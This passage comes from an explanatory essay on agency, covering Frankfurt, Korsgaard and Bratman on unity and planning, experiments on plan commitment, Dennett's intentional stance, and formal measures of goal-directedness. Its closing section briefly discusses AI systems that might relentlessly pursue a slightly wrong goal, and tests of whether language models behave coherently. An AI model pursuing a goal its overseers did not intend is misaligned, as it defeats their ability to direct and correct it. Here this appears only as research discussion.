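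Most of these philosophical accounts describe a relation among a person's motives rather than a part of her brain, so failing to find a matching part does not refute them. Velleman's account is the exception because it posits a desire to act on reasons. To find that desire, researchers would have to show that when a person judges one option to be better supported by reasons, her motive to choose it grows stronger than her expected reward would explain.

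### Unity as a fact and unity as an achievement

Unity can be a fact about how a brain works. The patient who kept a centimetre of his corpus callosum could locate a touch on either hand through no effort of his own. For Korsgaard, by contrast, a person achieves unity by governing herself, and she can fail. In *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, Schapiro (2014) agrees with Velleman that people must continually work to realise their agency.

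Frankfurt thinks reflection divides people, because it lets them look at their desires as if from outside, and that accepting those desires restores their unity. He also distinguishes unity at one time from unity over time. A man who idly flicks away a crumb may be wholehearted about it, but he would not mind if the wish to flick it disappeared. If he cares about something, he wants to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire when it fades. Michael Bratman explains unity over time more by plans than by caring.

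Korsgaard's argument begins with conflict, so evidence of conflicting controllers counts against the view that agents are already unified, but not against her view that unity is something they achieve. Evidence that adopting a principle makes no difference to what the controllers do would count against her. Some animal evidence also counts against Frankfurt's suggestion that division starts with reflection. The pigeon that loses grain by pecking is presumably not reflecting on its desires, yet it has two sources of the same movement.

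Whether people should aim at unity is a separate question. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's early essays are about when a desire belongs to a person, whereas the later ones treat wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that this ideal of a harmonious self has a serious drawback, which Huck Finn illustrates. Huck could have become wholehearted by giving up his belief that helping Jim was theft, but he had no one to help him question it. He could also have become wholehearted by ceasing to care about Jim, but then he would have turned Jim in with a clear conscience.

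## Intentions and plans as tools of coordination over time

Frankfurt and Korsgaard try to identify which motives or principles make an action a person's own. The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the more ordinary fact that people decide things in advance. Bratman (1987) developed a theory in which intentions are parts of larger plans. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) adds that intentions about the future do not reduce to desires and beliefs, and gives two reasons why people plan ahead. Thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it before the moment of action. People also need to coordinate their actions across different days and with other people.

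### A flight home on Sunday

In an example of Bratman's, he is in another city on Friday and would like both to be home in San Francisco by Sunday night and to stay until Monday. He can have both desires without making a mistake, but he can't sensibly intend both, because he knows he can't do both. So when he decides to fly on Sunday evening, he has to give up staying.

His plan is still partial because it leaves open how he will get to the airport, and it will fail if he doesn't settle that in time. He could take an afternoon limousine, a bus or a cab. He has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine without comparing it with the others. He then chooses between the cab and the bus in the ordinary way, weighing his desires for speed and convenience against the cost, and decides to take a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he goes out to find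 one without reconsidering whether to go home.

Suppose he hears on Sunday that cab fares have gone up. If he decided from scratch, he would choose the bus, which would now be worth $10 more to him than the cab. But to find that out he would have to look up the bus times, check them against his flight and perhaps cut short the visit to his friend. If avoiding that trouble is worth more than $10 to him, he does better to take the cab without reconsidering. If he hears instead that no cabs are running, he has to think again, because he can no longer carry out his plan.

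A person usually can't calculate whether a plan is worth reconsidering, because the calculation would take up the time he is trying to save. Bratman thinks habits determine which new facts make a person reconsider, and that these habits are reasonable if they serve that person well enough in the long run.

### Choosing between things that do not compare

A planner doesn't need to rank everything he wants. The traveller never has to decide how much he values being at home compared with seeing friends. His plans have to be consistent with one another and with his beliefs, but his desires can still conflict and can change from hour to hour.

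Intentions and plans help most when a person's values don't settle what to do. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. Neither option seems better to him, but they aren't equally good, since a small extra reason for one would not settle the matter. He decides to stay. Later he reconsiders, finds the options as hard to compare as before, and leaves. Each decision fits something he values, but Bratman says the man fails to govern himself over time by "shuffling" between them.

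Suppose the young man gets as far as Spain, then changes his mind again and goes home. His mother has spent weeks alone and the Free French have gained nothing, so the result is worse than if he had stayed, even though each decision fitted one of his values. Wentworth's committee avoids such losses because each member can veto any change that sets it back. The young man can avoid them by treating the question as settled once he has decided to stay, even though deciding did not make staying the better option.

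### Two restaurants

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people commit themselves like this when nobody asks them to. Fifty students steered a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. They were told to use as few steps as possible and offered a bonus for doing so. They were also warned that the figure had a 10% chance of drifting into a nearby cell at each step.

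In the first nine trials the drifts were random. In the tenth, the program waited for the student's first move towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the figure one cell the opposite way. The restaurant the student had been heading for was now two steps further away than the other. Thirty-five of the 50 students (70%) went there anyway.

The researchers gave the same task to a Markov decision process, a standard model that picks the move with the highest expected reward from its current position, with a little random noise. In all 50 runs it went to the nearer restaurant. The model's choice depends on where the figure is, not where it was heading, so its first move makes no difference after the push.

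Motor habit might explain this result, since someone who has just pressed the left key may press it again. Habit less easily explains what people did on other maps in the study, where barriers formed a crossroads with two equally short paths, one leading to a single restaurant and the other keeping both within reach. When the crossroads came four steps into the trip, people took the path that closed off one restaurant about 86% of the time, and 64% of the time in an online replication. The model had no preference. When the researchers shifted the restaurants slightly so that both paths kept both options open, the human preference disappeared.

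When the crossroads came at the start, the online participants showed the opposite preference, and only 34% took the path that closed off a restaurant. People seem to keep their options open until they decide, then make the decision harder to undo. Cheng and colleagues considered whether people were just saving mental effort, since one destination is easier to think about than two. But they point out that telling the two paths apart also takes effort, and that finding a new route across an empty grid takes very little.

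In a third experiment there were always two dots to eat, and each time the figure ate one, a new one appeared. When the leftover dot was five steps further away than the new one, people went for the leftover dot in 17% of trials. When the new dot was five steps further away, they went for the new dot in 4%. They seem to have planned the next trip before finishing the current one, which the model never did.

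Adding a reward for finishing what one has started could repair the model, but it could then fit almost any behaviour unless something other than the choices determines the size of that reward. Gustafsson makes this objection to distinguishing outcomes too finely.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the first experiment with 50 new people in each of four settings.

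| Setting | Kept to their first restaurant after the push | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a room | 56% | 1.24 |
| Playing beside a program they took for another participant | 88% | 1.88 |
| Playing beside another participant | 92% | 2.48 |
| Playing alone, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% | 1.88 |

In the ordinary trials the same people went to the wrong restaurant only 1.8% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the 56%. The increase when other people were present fits Bratman's point that plans help people coordinate, since others can rely on someone who doesn't keep changing course. Embarrassment at seeming indecisive could also have produced it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment first arose in cooperation and that people later applied it to themselves, but these experiments with adults can't test that. In *The development of commitment*,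 Zhai, Cheng and colleagues tested 50 children aged five and six. The six-year-olds stuck to a destination when a better one appeared, and the five-year-olds did not.

### When the reasons have gone

The students who walked two extra steps made their results worse, and Cheng and colleagues compare such persistence with the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Such persistence is a problem for Bratman. If plans are worth having only because they help people get what they want, keeping one that no longer does seems like superstition. J. J. C. Smart made the same charge, which he called "rule-worship", against moralists who justify a rule by its good results and then follow it when breaking it would plainly do more good.

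Bratman answers by limiting what habits may decide. They settle the unclear cases, but a person must reconsider if it is obvious to him that changing the plan would be worth the trouble and he has no special reason to distrust his judgement. That seems right for the traveller. The students' case is less clear, because a nearer restaurant on a small grid is easy to see, but it saved only two key presses, which was perhaps not worth a second thought.

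Bratman suggests that designers of an artificial planner could leave this exception out and build in whichever rules of reconsideration work best overall, since the machine is not the one justifying the rules. But a person who justifies a habit by its results has to deal with cases where he can see that the habit is producing a bad result.

### The toxin

A person who tries to unify her life by adopting whatever plans would be most useful to have can fail, and *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows why. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get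 the money. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink.

By the afternoon she will have the money or she won't, and drinking can't change that, so she will have no reason to drink. Since she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs.

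Edward McClennen disagreed, arguing that the woman should be a "resolute" chooser, who forms the intention and then drinks, because people with that policy get the million. He saw the case as a problem of coordination between her present and future selves, so he thought Bratman's own theory should favour drinking. Bratman replied that by the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking gains her nothing, so this is the kind of case in which she must reconsider.

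### Only the present self

A more radical objection is that a person's past decisions have no authority over her. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for judging whether someone is rational, her relation to herself at another time is not importantly different from her relation to another person. According to Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, Hedden claims that each requirement of rationality applies at a single time, and that a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should count in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

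On this view, the traveller on Sunday should treat Friday's decision to take a cab like a friend's advice, and give it weight if he thinks he knew something on Friday that he has since forgotten. Sartre's young man has forgotten nothing, so he is not irrational to shuffle between his options. Hedden supports the view with puzzles about personal identity, such as imagined cases in which one person divides into two and it is unclear who inherits the earlier plans.

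Podgorski (2016) objected that reasoning is a process that takes time and can go well or badly. Hedden answered in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that any requirements on such processes derive from more basic requirements on a person at a single moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement, to fill in the details of one's partial plans, must extend over time. The traveller does nothing wrong by not knowing on Friday or Saturday how he will get to the airport, but if he never decides, he misses his flight. Hedden could reply that the traveller makes his mistake at the moment when he believes he must choose now and doesn't. Bratman's rule that plans must be as detailed as one believes is now required can be read the same way.

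The dispute is about what is rational, so evidence that people stick to their choices can't settle it. But an experiment could show whether people treat their past selves as strangers. After the push, a second player who knows where the first was heading could take over the figure. If the second player went on to the original restaurant less often than the first would have, that would mean the decision matters to people because it was their own.

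### Acting together with oneself

Bratman's later essays try to explain why coordination over time should matter. He compares a person carrying out a plan to people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts to how the other goes about it. Similarly, a traveller who plans on Friday to go to the airport on Sunday intends to get there by way of what he will intend on Sunday, and on Sunday he acts to fit what he settled on Friday. His earlier intentions can influence his later ones but not the reverse, as with generations of builders working on one cathedral.

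McClennen described the relation between a person's earlier and later selves as a bargain. Bratman thinks this can't be right, because the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one breaks the bargain.

Temptation is the hard case. A man who expects to want to drink heavily at a party resolves that morning to have only one glass. At the party he thinks that drinking more would be better, though he will regret it the next day if he does. If he keeps his resolution, he acts against his present judgement, and if he drinks more, he abandons his plan, so he seems to fail to govern himself either way. Bratman's solution is that the man may also have the goal of governing himself over time. If this goal matters enough to him, it can change his present judgement in favour of stopping at one glass, so that he follows both his judgement and his plan.

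Bratman argues that the same goal doesn't favour drinking the toxin, even though that too would carry out a plan, because plans like these extend to how the person will look back on them. The woman would regret having made herself ill for nothing, whereas the man at the party won't regret having stopped.

This reply works only for people who have the goal. Bratman gives a man who does not care whether his life is coherent no reason to stop at one glass, much as Enoch's "shmagent" has no reason to be an agent. Bratman says the goal is worth wanting but can be outweighed. *On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts that self-governance can support the rules of rationality at a single time but doubts that it can support rules about sticking to plans.

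Richard Holton relies less on a further goal than on not reopening the question. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he treats resolutions as a special kind of intention that helps people withstand temptation. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, describes Holton's account as a pair of intentions, one to have one glass and another not to let temptation change that. If the second intention holds, the man's judgement never shifts. Bratman agrees that refusing to reconsider often works, but thinks people sometimes do reconsider at the party and still stop at one glass.

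Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. This resembles Watson's objection that Frankfurt's higher-order desires are only more desires. Holton also holds that keeping a resolution takes effort, which uses up willpower as exercise tires a muscle. The experiments behind that idea have not replicated well, and a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no effect. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the underlying puzzle, which is that an act can seem rational given a person's present beliefs and desires but irrational given his resolution.

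### What never passes through a plan

Bratman accepts that people do some things on purpose without a plan, such as scratching an itch, and thinks the question of self-governance over time hardly arises for such actions. Other behaviour conflicts with a plan the person already has. The man in the hall had a new bulb in his pocket and meant to fit it, but he still flipped the switch. WH could move his left hand deliberately if he concentrated, but his decisions didn't stop it from gripping the table tennis ball. In such cases nothing is wrong with the plan, and the movement comes from a process that the plan doesn't control.

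Planning also depends on processes of that kind. The traveller's habits usually determine whether he thinks again when he hears about the fares. If they were bad habits, he would either reopen every decision or miss the news that no cabs were running. So a person's plans stay coherent partly because of rules he did not deliberately adopt.

People can still plan around responses they can't govern. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had himself tied to the mast. Bratman calls this managing oneself over time rather than governing oneself, since Ulysses had no control once the song began. A dieter who keeps no cake in the house does something similar. She responds to cake as she did before, but she has planned her shopping so that she seldom encounters it.

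## Whether the goals of a divided system are objective

A dieter who keeps no cake at home may still eat it at parties. One could describe her as someone who wants to lose weight and sometimes fails, or who has one policy for shops and another for parties. Researchers who ask which description is right assume that some fact makes it right. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a fact exists and where to look for it.

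### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett looks to prediction to settle what goals a system has. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants.

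Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, it really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market from the motions of particles. They foresee exactly how a broker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also see him as someone who wants the shares, they miss that he could have ordered them in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

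### Counting the exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which blocks of ten black and ten white dots alternate to form bars, and random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot's color. One could instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. If this takes fewer than 900 bits, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it. With enough noise, the list becomes so long that this method saves no bits.

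The same accounting works for behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman drives home by one of four routes. Recording her route takes 2 bits a day, or 256 bits for 128 days. One description of her behaviour is that she wants to get home as quickly as possible, given what she knows about the traffic. It takes 60 bits to write down and gets 10 days wrong. Another is a list of four policies, such as "take the river road when it rains". Each policy takes 20 bits, and the list gets 6 days wrong. Correcting an error takes 9 bits, 7 to identify the day and 2 to identify the route.

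Then a new bridge changes which routes are quickest. The woman changes her routes, so the list needs four new policies, while the goal stays the same. Both descriptions make errors as often as before. Identifying one of 256 days takes 8 bits, so each correction now takes 10.

| Period | Recording every route | Goal plus corrections | Policies plus corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 128 days | 256 bits | 60 + 10 × 9 = 150 bits | 80 + 6 × 9 = 134 bits |
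| All 256 days | 512 bits | 60 + 20 × 10 = 260 bits | 160 + 12 × 10 = 280 bits |

The policies give the shorter description at first, but the goal gives the shorter one over the whole period because it also covers the new conditions. If the woman had kept to her old routes, the original four policies would have described them in 200 bits. The goal might then have been wrong on 60 of the later days, and with corrections it would have taken 760 bits, more than recording every route. Experimenters who devalue a rat's food after training rely on the same reasoning, since a goal and a habit predict the same behaviour until conditions change.

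In the table, both descriptions are shorter than the full record, so by Dennett's 1991 standard both patterns are real. He thinks the choice between a simple description with many errors and a complicated one with few can depend on what the observer needs. Someone betting on the woman's route could make money with either description if he allowed for its error rate. In *True Believers* he is stricter, saying that a person has a belief if it appears in the most predictive interpretation of her behaviour.

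### Lecterns, thermostats and lookup tables

Dennett argues that this standard does not attribute desires to a lectern, even though a lectern behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is. His reason is that everyone could already predict that it would stay put, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power.

The thermostat is a harder case, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" does predict what it will do. An engineer doesn't need that description, but Dennett accepts that the thermostat has something like a belief and says that people differ from it only in degree. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its states to temperature in particular. If it had more ways to detect cold and respond to it, such as choosing and buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs. A person has so many connections to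 the world that almost no other interpretation of her states would fit.

A stricter test excludes the thermostat. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts a definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooling and makes the room colder. The pigeon that keeps pecking a key after pecking starts to cancel its grain fails in much the same way. But a rat that stops pressing a lever when food comes anyway passes, and the same pigeon might pass with some other action. For an animal with several controllers, the result can therefore depend on which action is tested.

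The philosopher Ned Block raised another difficulty. A machine could in principle store a sensible response to every possible situation and look up the right one each time. Its behaviour would match a person's, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. The nearest thing to a reply in *True Believers* is that the number of possible situations grows exponentially. If ten different things could happen at each step, a table covering every history of 20 steps would need more than 10²⁰ entries, about a billion for every neuron in a human brain. Any real system the size of a brain that behaves sensibly must therefore use a method that needs less storage. This is a good reason to think that people are not lookup tables, but Block's point was about what intelligence is, and the practical impossibility of building the table does not answer it.

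### Rival interpretations and goals in the head

Two interpretations can also predict a person's behavior about equally well and still differ on what she wants. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who both try to predict what a woman called Ella will do. They usually agree. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither is noticeably more accurate overall. They may disagree even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about which of them describes her real beliefs and desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

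He expects such ties to be rare for people as a whole, because a person does so much that few interpretations fit all of it, just as a long coded message seldom has two sensible solutions. But he thinks they do occur in self-deception and in people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs, which are the cases where we would most want a definite answer.

Realists about the mind think that facts about the brain settle which goals a system has. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from matching structures in the head, which he thought were like sentences in an inner language. On this view, a driver who buckles her seatbelt out of habit acts on a desire for safety only if a representation of that desire helps to cause the movement. By Dennett's standard, she wants to be safe if assuming so predicts a great deal of what she does.

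Dennett replies that a pattern can arise without a copy of itself producing it. He made bars like those in his first picture by a different process, starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly changing small groups of dots to the colour of their majority. Brains may also have come to follow rules of good design without representing them, as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics. He still expects some version of the inner language theory to prove correct, because a finite brain copes with so many situations, but he treats this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

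Millhouse (2021) takes a position between the two. He counts a physical system as instantiating a pattern well if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having that pattern. This allows for many kinds of mechanism, but it ties the pattern more closely to the physical system than prediction alone does.

### One behaviour and many sets of values

Dennett assumes that people are roughly rational and then works out what they want. Without that assumption, an observer can learn almost nothing about their values from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, with whatever biases and errors the person has. An observer who sees only the behaviour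 has to infer both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

In a simplified version of the popcorn experiment, a woman eats fresh popcorn everywhere, but eats stale popcorn in the cinema and not in a meeting room. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the value of eating the popcorn, then the value of leaving it uneaten.

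| Situation | What she does | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, cinema | Eats | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Stale, cinema | Eats | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Fresh, meeting room | Eats | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Stale, meeting room | Leaves | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Planner | | Does these things whatever their value | Picks the higher value | Picks the lower value | Picks the higher value, but always eats in the cinema |

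In pair A, the person values nothing and acts mechanically. In pair B, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. In pair C, she hates everything she does and always fails to avoid it. All three fit her behaviour as well as the ordinary interpretation does. More observation would not help, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

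When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle does not help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and pairs A, B and C contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as a pair can be. The ordinary reading also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how strong the habit is, so it is probably longer. If we reverse all its values and make the planner pick the worst option, we get a pair of nearly the same length in which she loves stale popcorn. Counting the program's running time as well does not change the result.

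The proof depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the ordinary reading had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, and they argue, but do not prove, that the ordinary reading has a longer description in these. Still, it is hard to see how simplicity alone could rule out the reading that someone who eats stale popcorn is perfectly rational and loves it.

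Further assumptions can settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative because observation alone cannot supply them. Two would be enough for the cinema-goer: that she is right about the taste when she says she likes fresh popcorn and dislikes stale, and that the value of eating popcorn depends only on its taste. Together they rule out all three odd pairs and the reversed reading. Without the second, she might also value popcorn as part of going to the cinema, as De Houwer suggested, so eating it stale would not be a mistake. The dispute over the real experiment is partly about the second assumption, which is one reason the eating data could not end it.

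Helping a person get what she wants also requires such assumptions. For any course of action a helper might choose, there is some set of values by which it is at least half as bad as the worst possible choice. People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

Assumptions about values also make it possible to infer beliefs. Levine describes an agent that must choose between two treatments, when a hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose that treatment A can cure only patients with the factor and treatment B only those without it, and that a doctor cares only about cures. If she switches from B to A when the chance of the factor passes 40%, she is indifferent at that point, so

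0.4 × (cure rate of A) = 0.6 × (cure rate of B)

and she must think A is 1.5 times as effective where it works. But if nobody knows what she cares about, she might think the treatments equally effective and value a cure by A 1.5 times as much. Her choices would be the same.

Looking inside a person might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, for Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which she wanted by seeing whether her estimate came from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if he knew which process in her brain represented the cards. Hayden and Niv's doubts about value neurons are similar, since researchers can record a signal without knowing what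 it represents.

### Goal-seekers and devices

Some researchers have turned Dennett's stances into formal tests. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a device, which only reacts to its inputs. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device has a rule for what to do next, given its last move and what is in front of it. Each agent's goal is to reach a particular balloon, and it usually takes an optimal step towards it.

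The program computes how probable the triangle's path would be if a device had produced it, averaged over all the devices, and does the same for the agents. If both kinds of system were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is an agent is

P(path if agent) / (P(path if agent) + P(path if device))

The table gives the negative logarithm of each of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

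| What the triangle did | Score as device | Score as agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not | Depends on the assumption |
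| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The fifth row matters most for a divided system. The triangle looks like a device if the observer assumes it has one fixed goal, and like an agent if the observer allows its goal to change. The model assumes that changes are rare, so each one makes the path less probable. If the goal changed at every step, the agent description would therefore have no advantage over the device description. Jeremy, the student in Korsgaard's example who sets out to study and follows one impulse after another to a bar, would fall somewhere between an agent and a device.

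The test can favor describing a system by a goal even without evidence that the system plans. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while describing it as trying to win is short and predicts its moves well. So a brain could consist entirely of stored policies and still be easiest to describe by a goal, if learning had shaped all the policies towards the same result.

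The conclusion also depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. Someone watching the triangle turn at walls might say that it wants to avoid them, but the list of goals did not include avoiding walls. If the devices include every possible computer program, one of those programs computes what an agent with a given goal would do, so the only penalty for treating the agent as a device is the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's prior knowledge.

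MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a given utility function predicts behaviour. For each possible level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, and then find which of these policies best predicts what the system does. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and goes to the side with the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is "80% towards the cheese", which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.72 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

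Because the definition covers every possible level of success, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 for cheese. The score measures how strongly the cheese affects the mouse's choices, so one has to check separately whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity with reversed values.

### Whether the measures depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. One problem is that the measures do not separate having a goal from being able to affect it. If there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse scores zero, even one desperately searching for some. They note that a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues may avoid this by first measuring what a system can do and then how fully it uses that ability.

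A more serious problem is how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or to claim the food for later. One can always add another condition, and many of these goals predict the same behaviour in the maze. Competition between two mice makes goals even harder to measure, because one may walk away from the cheese to mislead the other, and the amount of calculation grows rapidly with the number of possible decisions.

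Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, since the networks' activity might have been more informative than their weights. They also cite a result from mice that is more relevant to brains, in which neurons tracked how far the animal had got through a task and did not need to represent the goal itself.

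They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. That seems right, but it allows a modest kind of objectivity. Once two observers agree on a list of possible goals, a list of rival rules and a penalty for each error, they will calculate the same answer, which may be one that neither wanted. The observer still needs a reason for choosing those lists, such as a particular decision that the answer is supposed to inform.

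### Careers and glances

The scale of the description is one such choice. Dennett points out that the intentional stance cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but may let us predict with great confidence that he will not buy shares in utilities today. He sees this as a strength, because a prediction that ignores the details still holds when they change.

A person can have a goal at one scale and none at a finer one. Suppose a woman wants to become a surgeon. This goal predicts that over ten years she will take the required courses, apply to a second medical school if the first rejects her, and move to another city for training. A list of separate policies would need a new entry for each of these, and would not have predicted the second application. But the goal does not predict that her eyes will turn towards something that moves at the edge of her vision during a lecture. Saying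 that she wants to see what moved is no shorter than the rule "look towards sudden movement" and predicts no more. As with the thermostat, a goal and a rule describe the glance equally well.

This does not guarantee that every career has a goal behind it. Someone else may become a surgeon because he always chose what his friends chose, took whichever post came up first, and never looked for another when one fell through. A few local policies would then predict his career better than any ambition, even if he sincerely called surgery a lifelong dream. To tell whether he had the goal, one would look at what he did when the easy next step led away from it.

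The dieter can be described in the same way. Over several months, "she wants to lose weight" may predict what she buys, which restaurants she suggests and how she changes her plans after a holiday. At a party, "she eats cake within reach" may better predict what she does in the next minute. Both descriptions can be accurate, so the unified account can hold over months and the patchwork account over minutes. They conflict only where they predict different things about the same behaviour, such as whether she will still avoid buying cake once the shop offers free samples at the door.

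## How consistent trained AI systems are in their errors and preferences

Researchers can put the same question to an AI system thirty times and start it afresh each time, which nobody can do with a dieter at a party. This makes it easier to test whether the system behaves as if it had one set of goals. Most tests so far use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and which developers then train to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The unified and patchwork accounts make different predictions about them:

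- Errors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguishes AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from AI that pursues no consistent goal. A system with one wrong goal should keep failing in the same way, while a patchwork should fail in different ways.
- Preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a model that really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, and that its choices in one situation should help predict its choices in others. In a patchwork, preferences should depend on cues such as the wording of the question.
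- Changes. When Dickinson's rats no longer valued their food, those pressing out of habit carried on. By the same reasoning, if a system has one set of goals, a change to a goal should show wherever that goal matters. In a patchwork, a change to one policy should leave the others much as they were.

### Limits of the comparison with brains

Natural selection has given animals drives, such as thirst, that help them stay alive. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models have no such drives, and that they pick up human values from text but get their goals from the user's prompt. If he is right, the conflict between needs that Dulberg and colleagues built into their simulated agent has no close counterpart in a language model.

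A language model can also give two different answers even though nothing in the model has changed, because it usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. When a mouse changes strategy halfway through a session, by contrast, something in the mouse has changed.

Developers also train models to adopt whatever goal the prompt gives them. A model that maximises profit for one user and cuts emissions for another is working as intended, so behaviour that changes with a cue is evidence of many separate policies only when the cue should not matter.

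### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory says that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. People seem to be the smartest animals, and he calls them "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. He points out that many people who worry about superintelligent AI assume the opposite when they imagine a system that relentlessly pursues a slightly wrong goal.

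He tested this with 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and AI models), entities that ranked higher in intelligence ranked lower in coherence.

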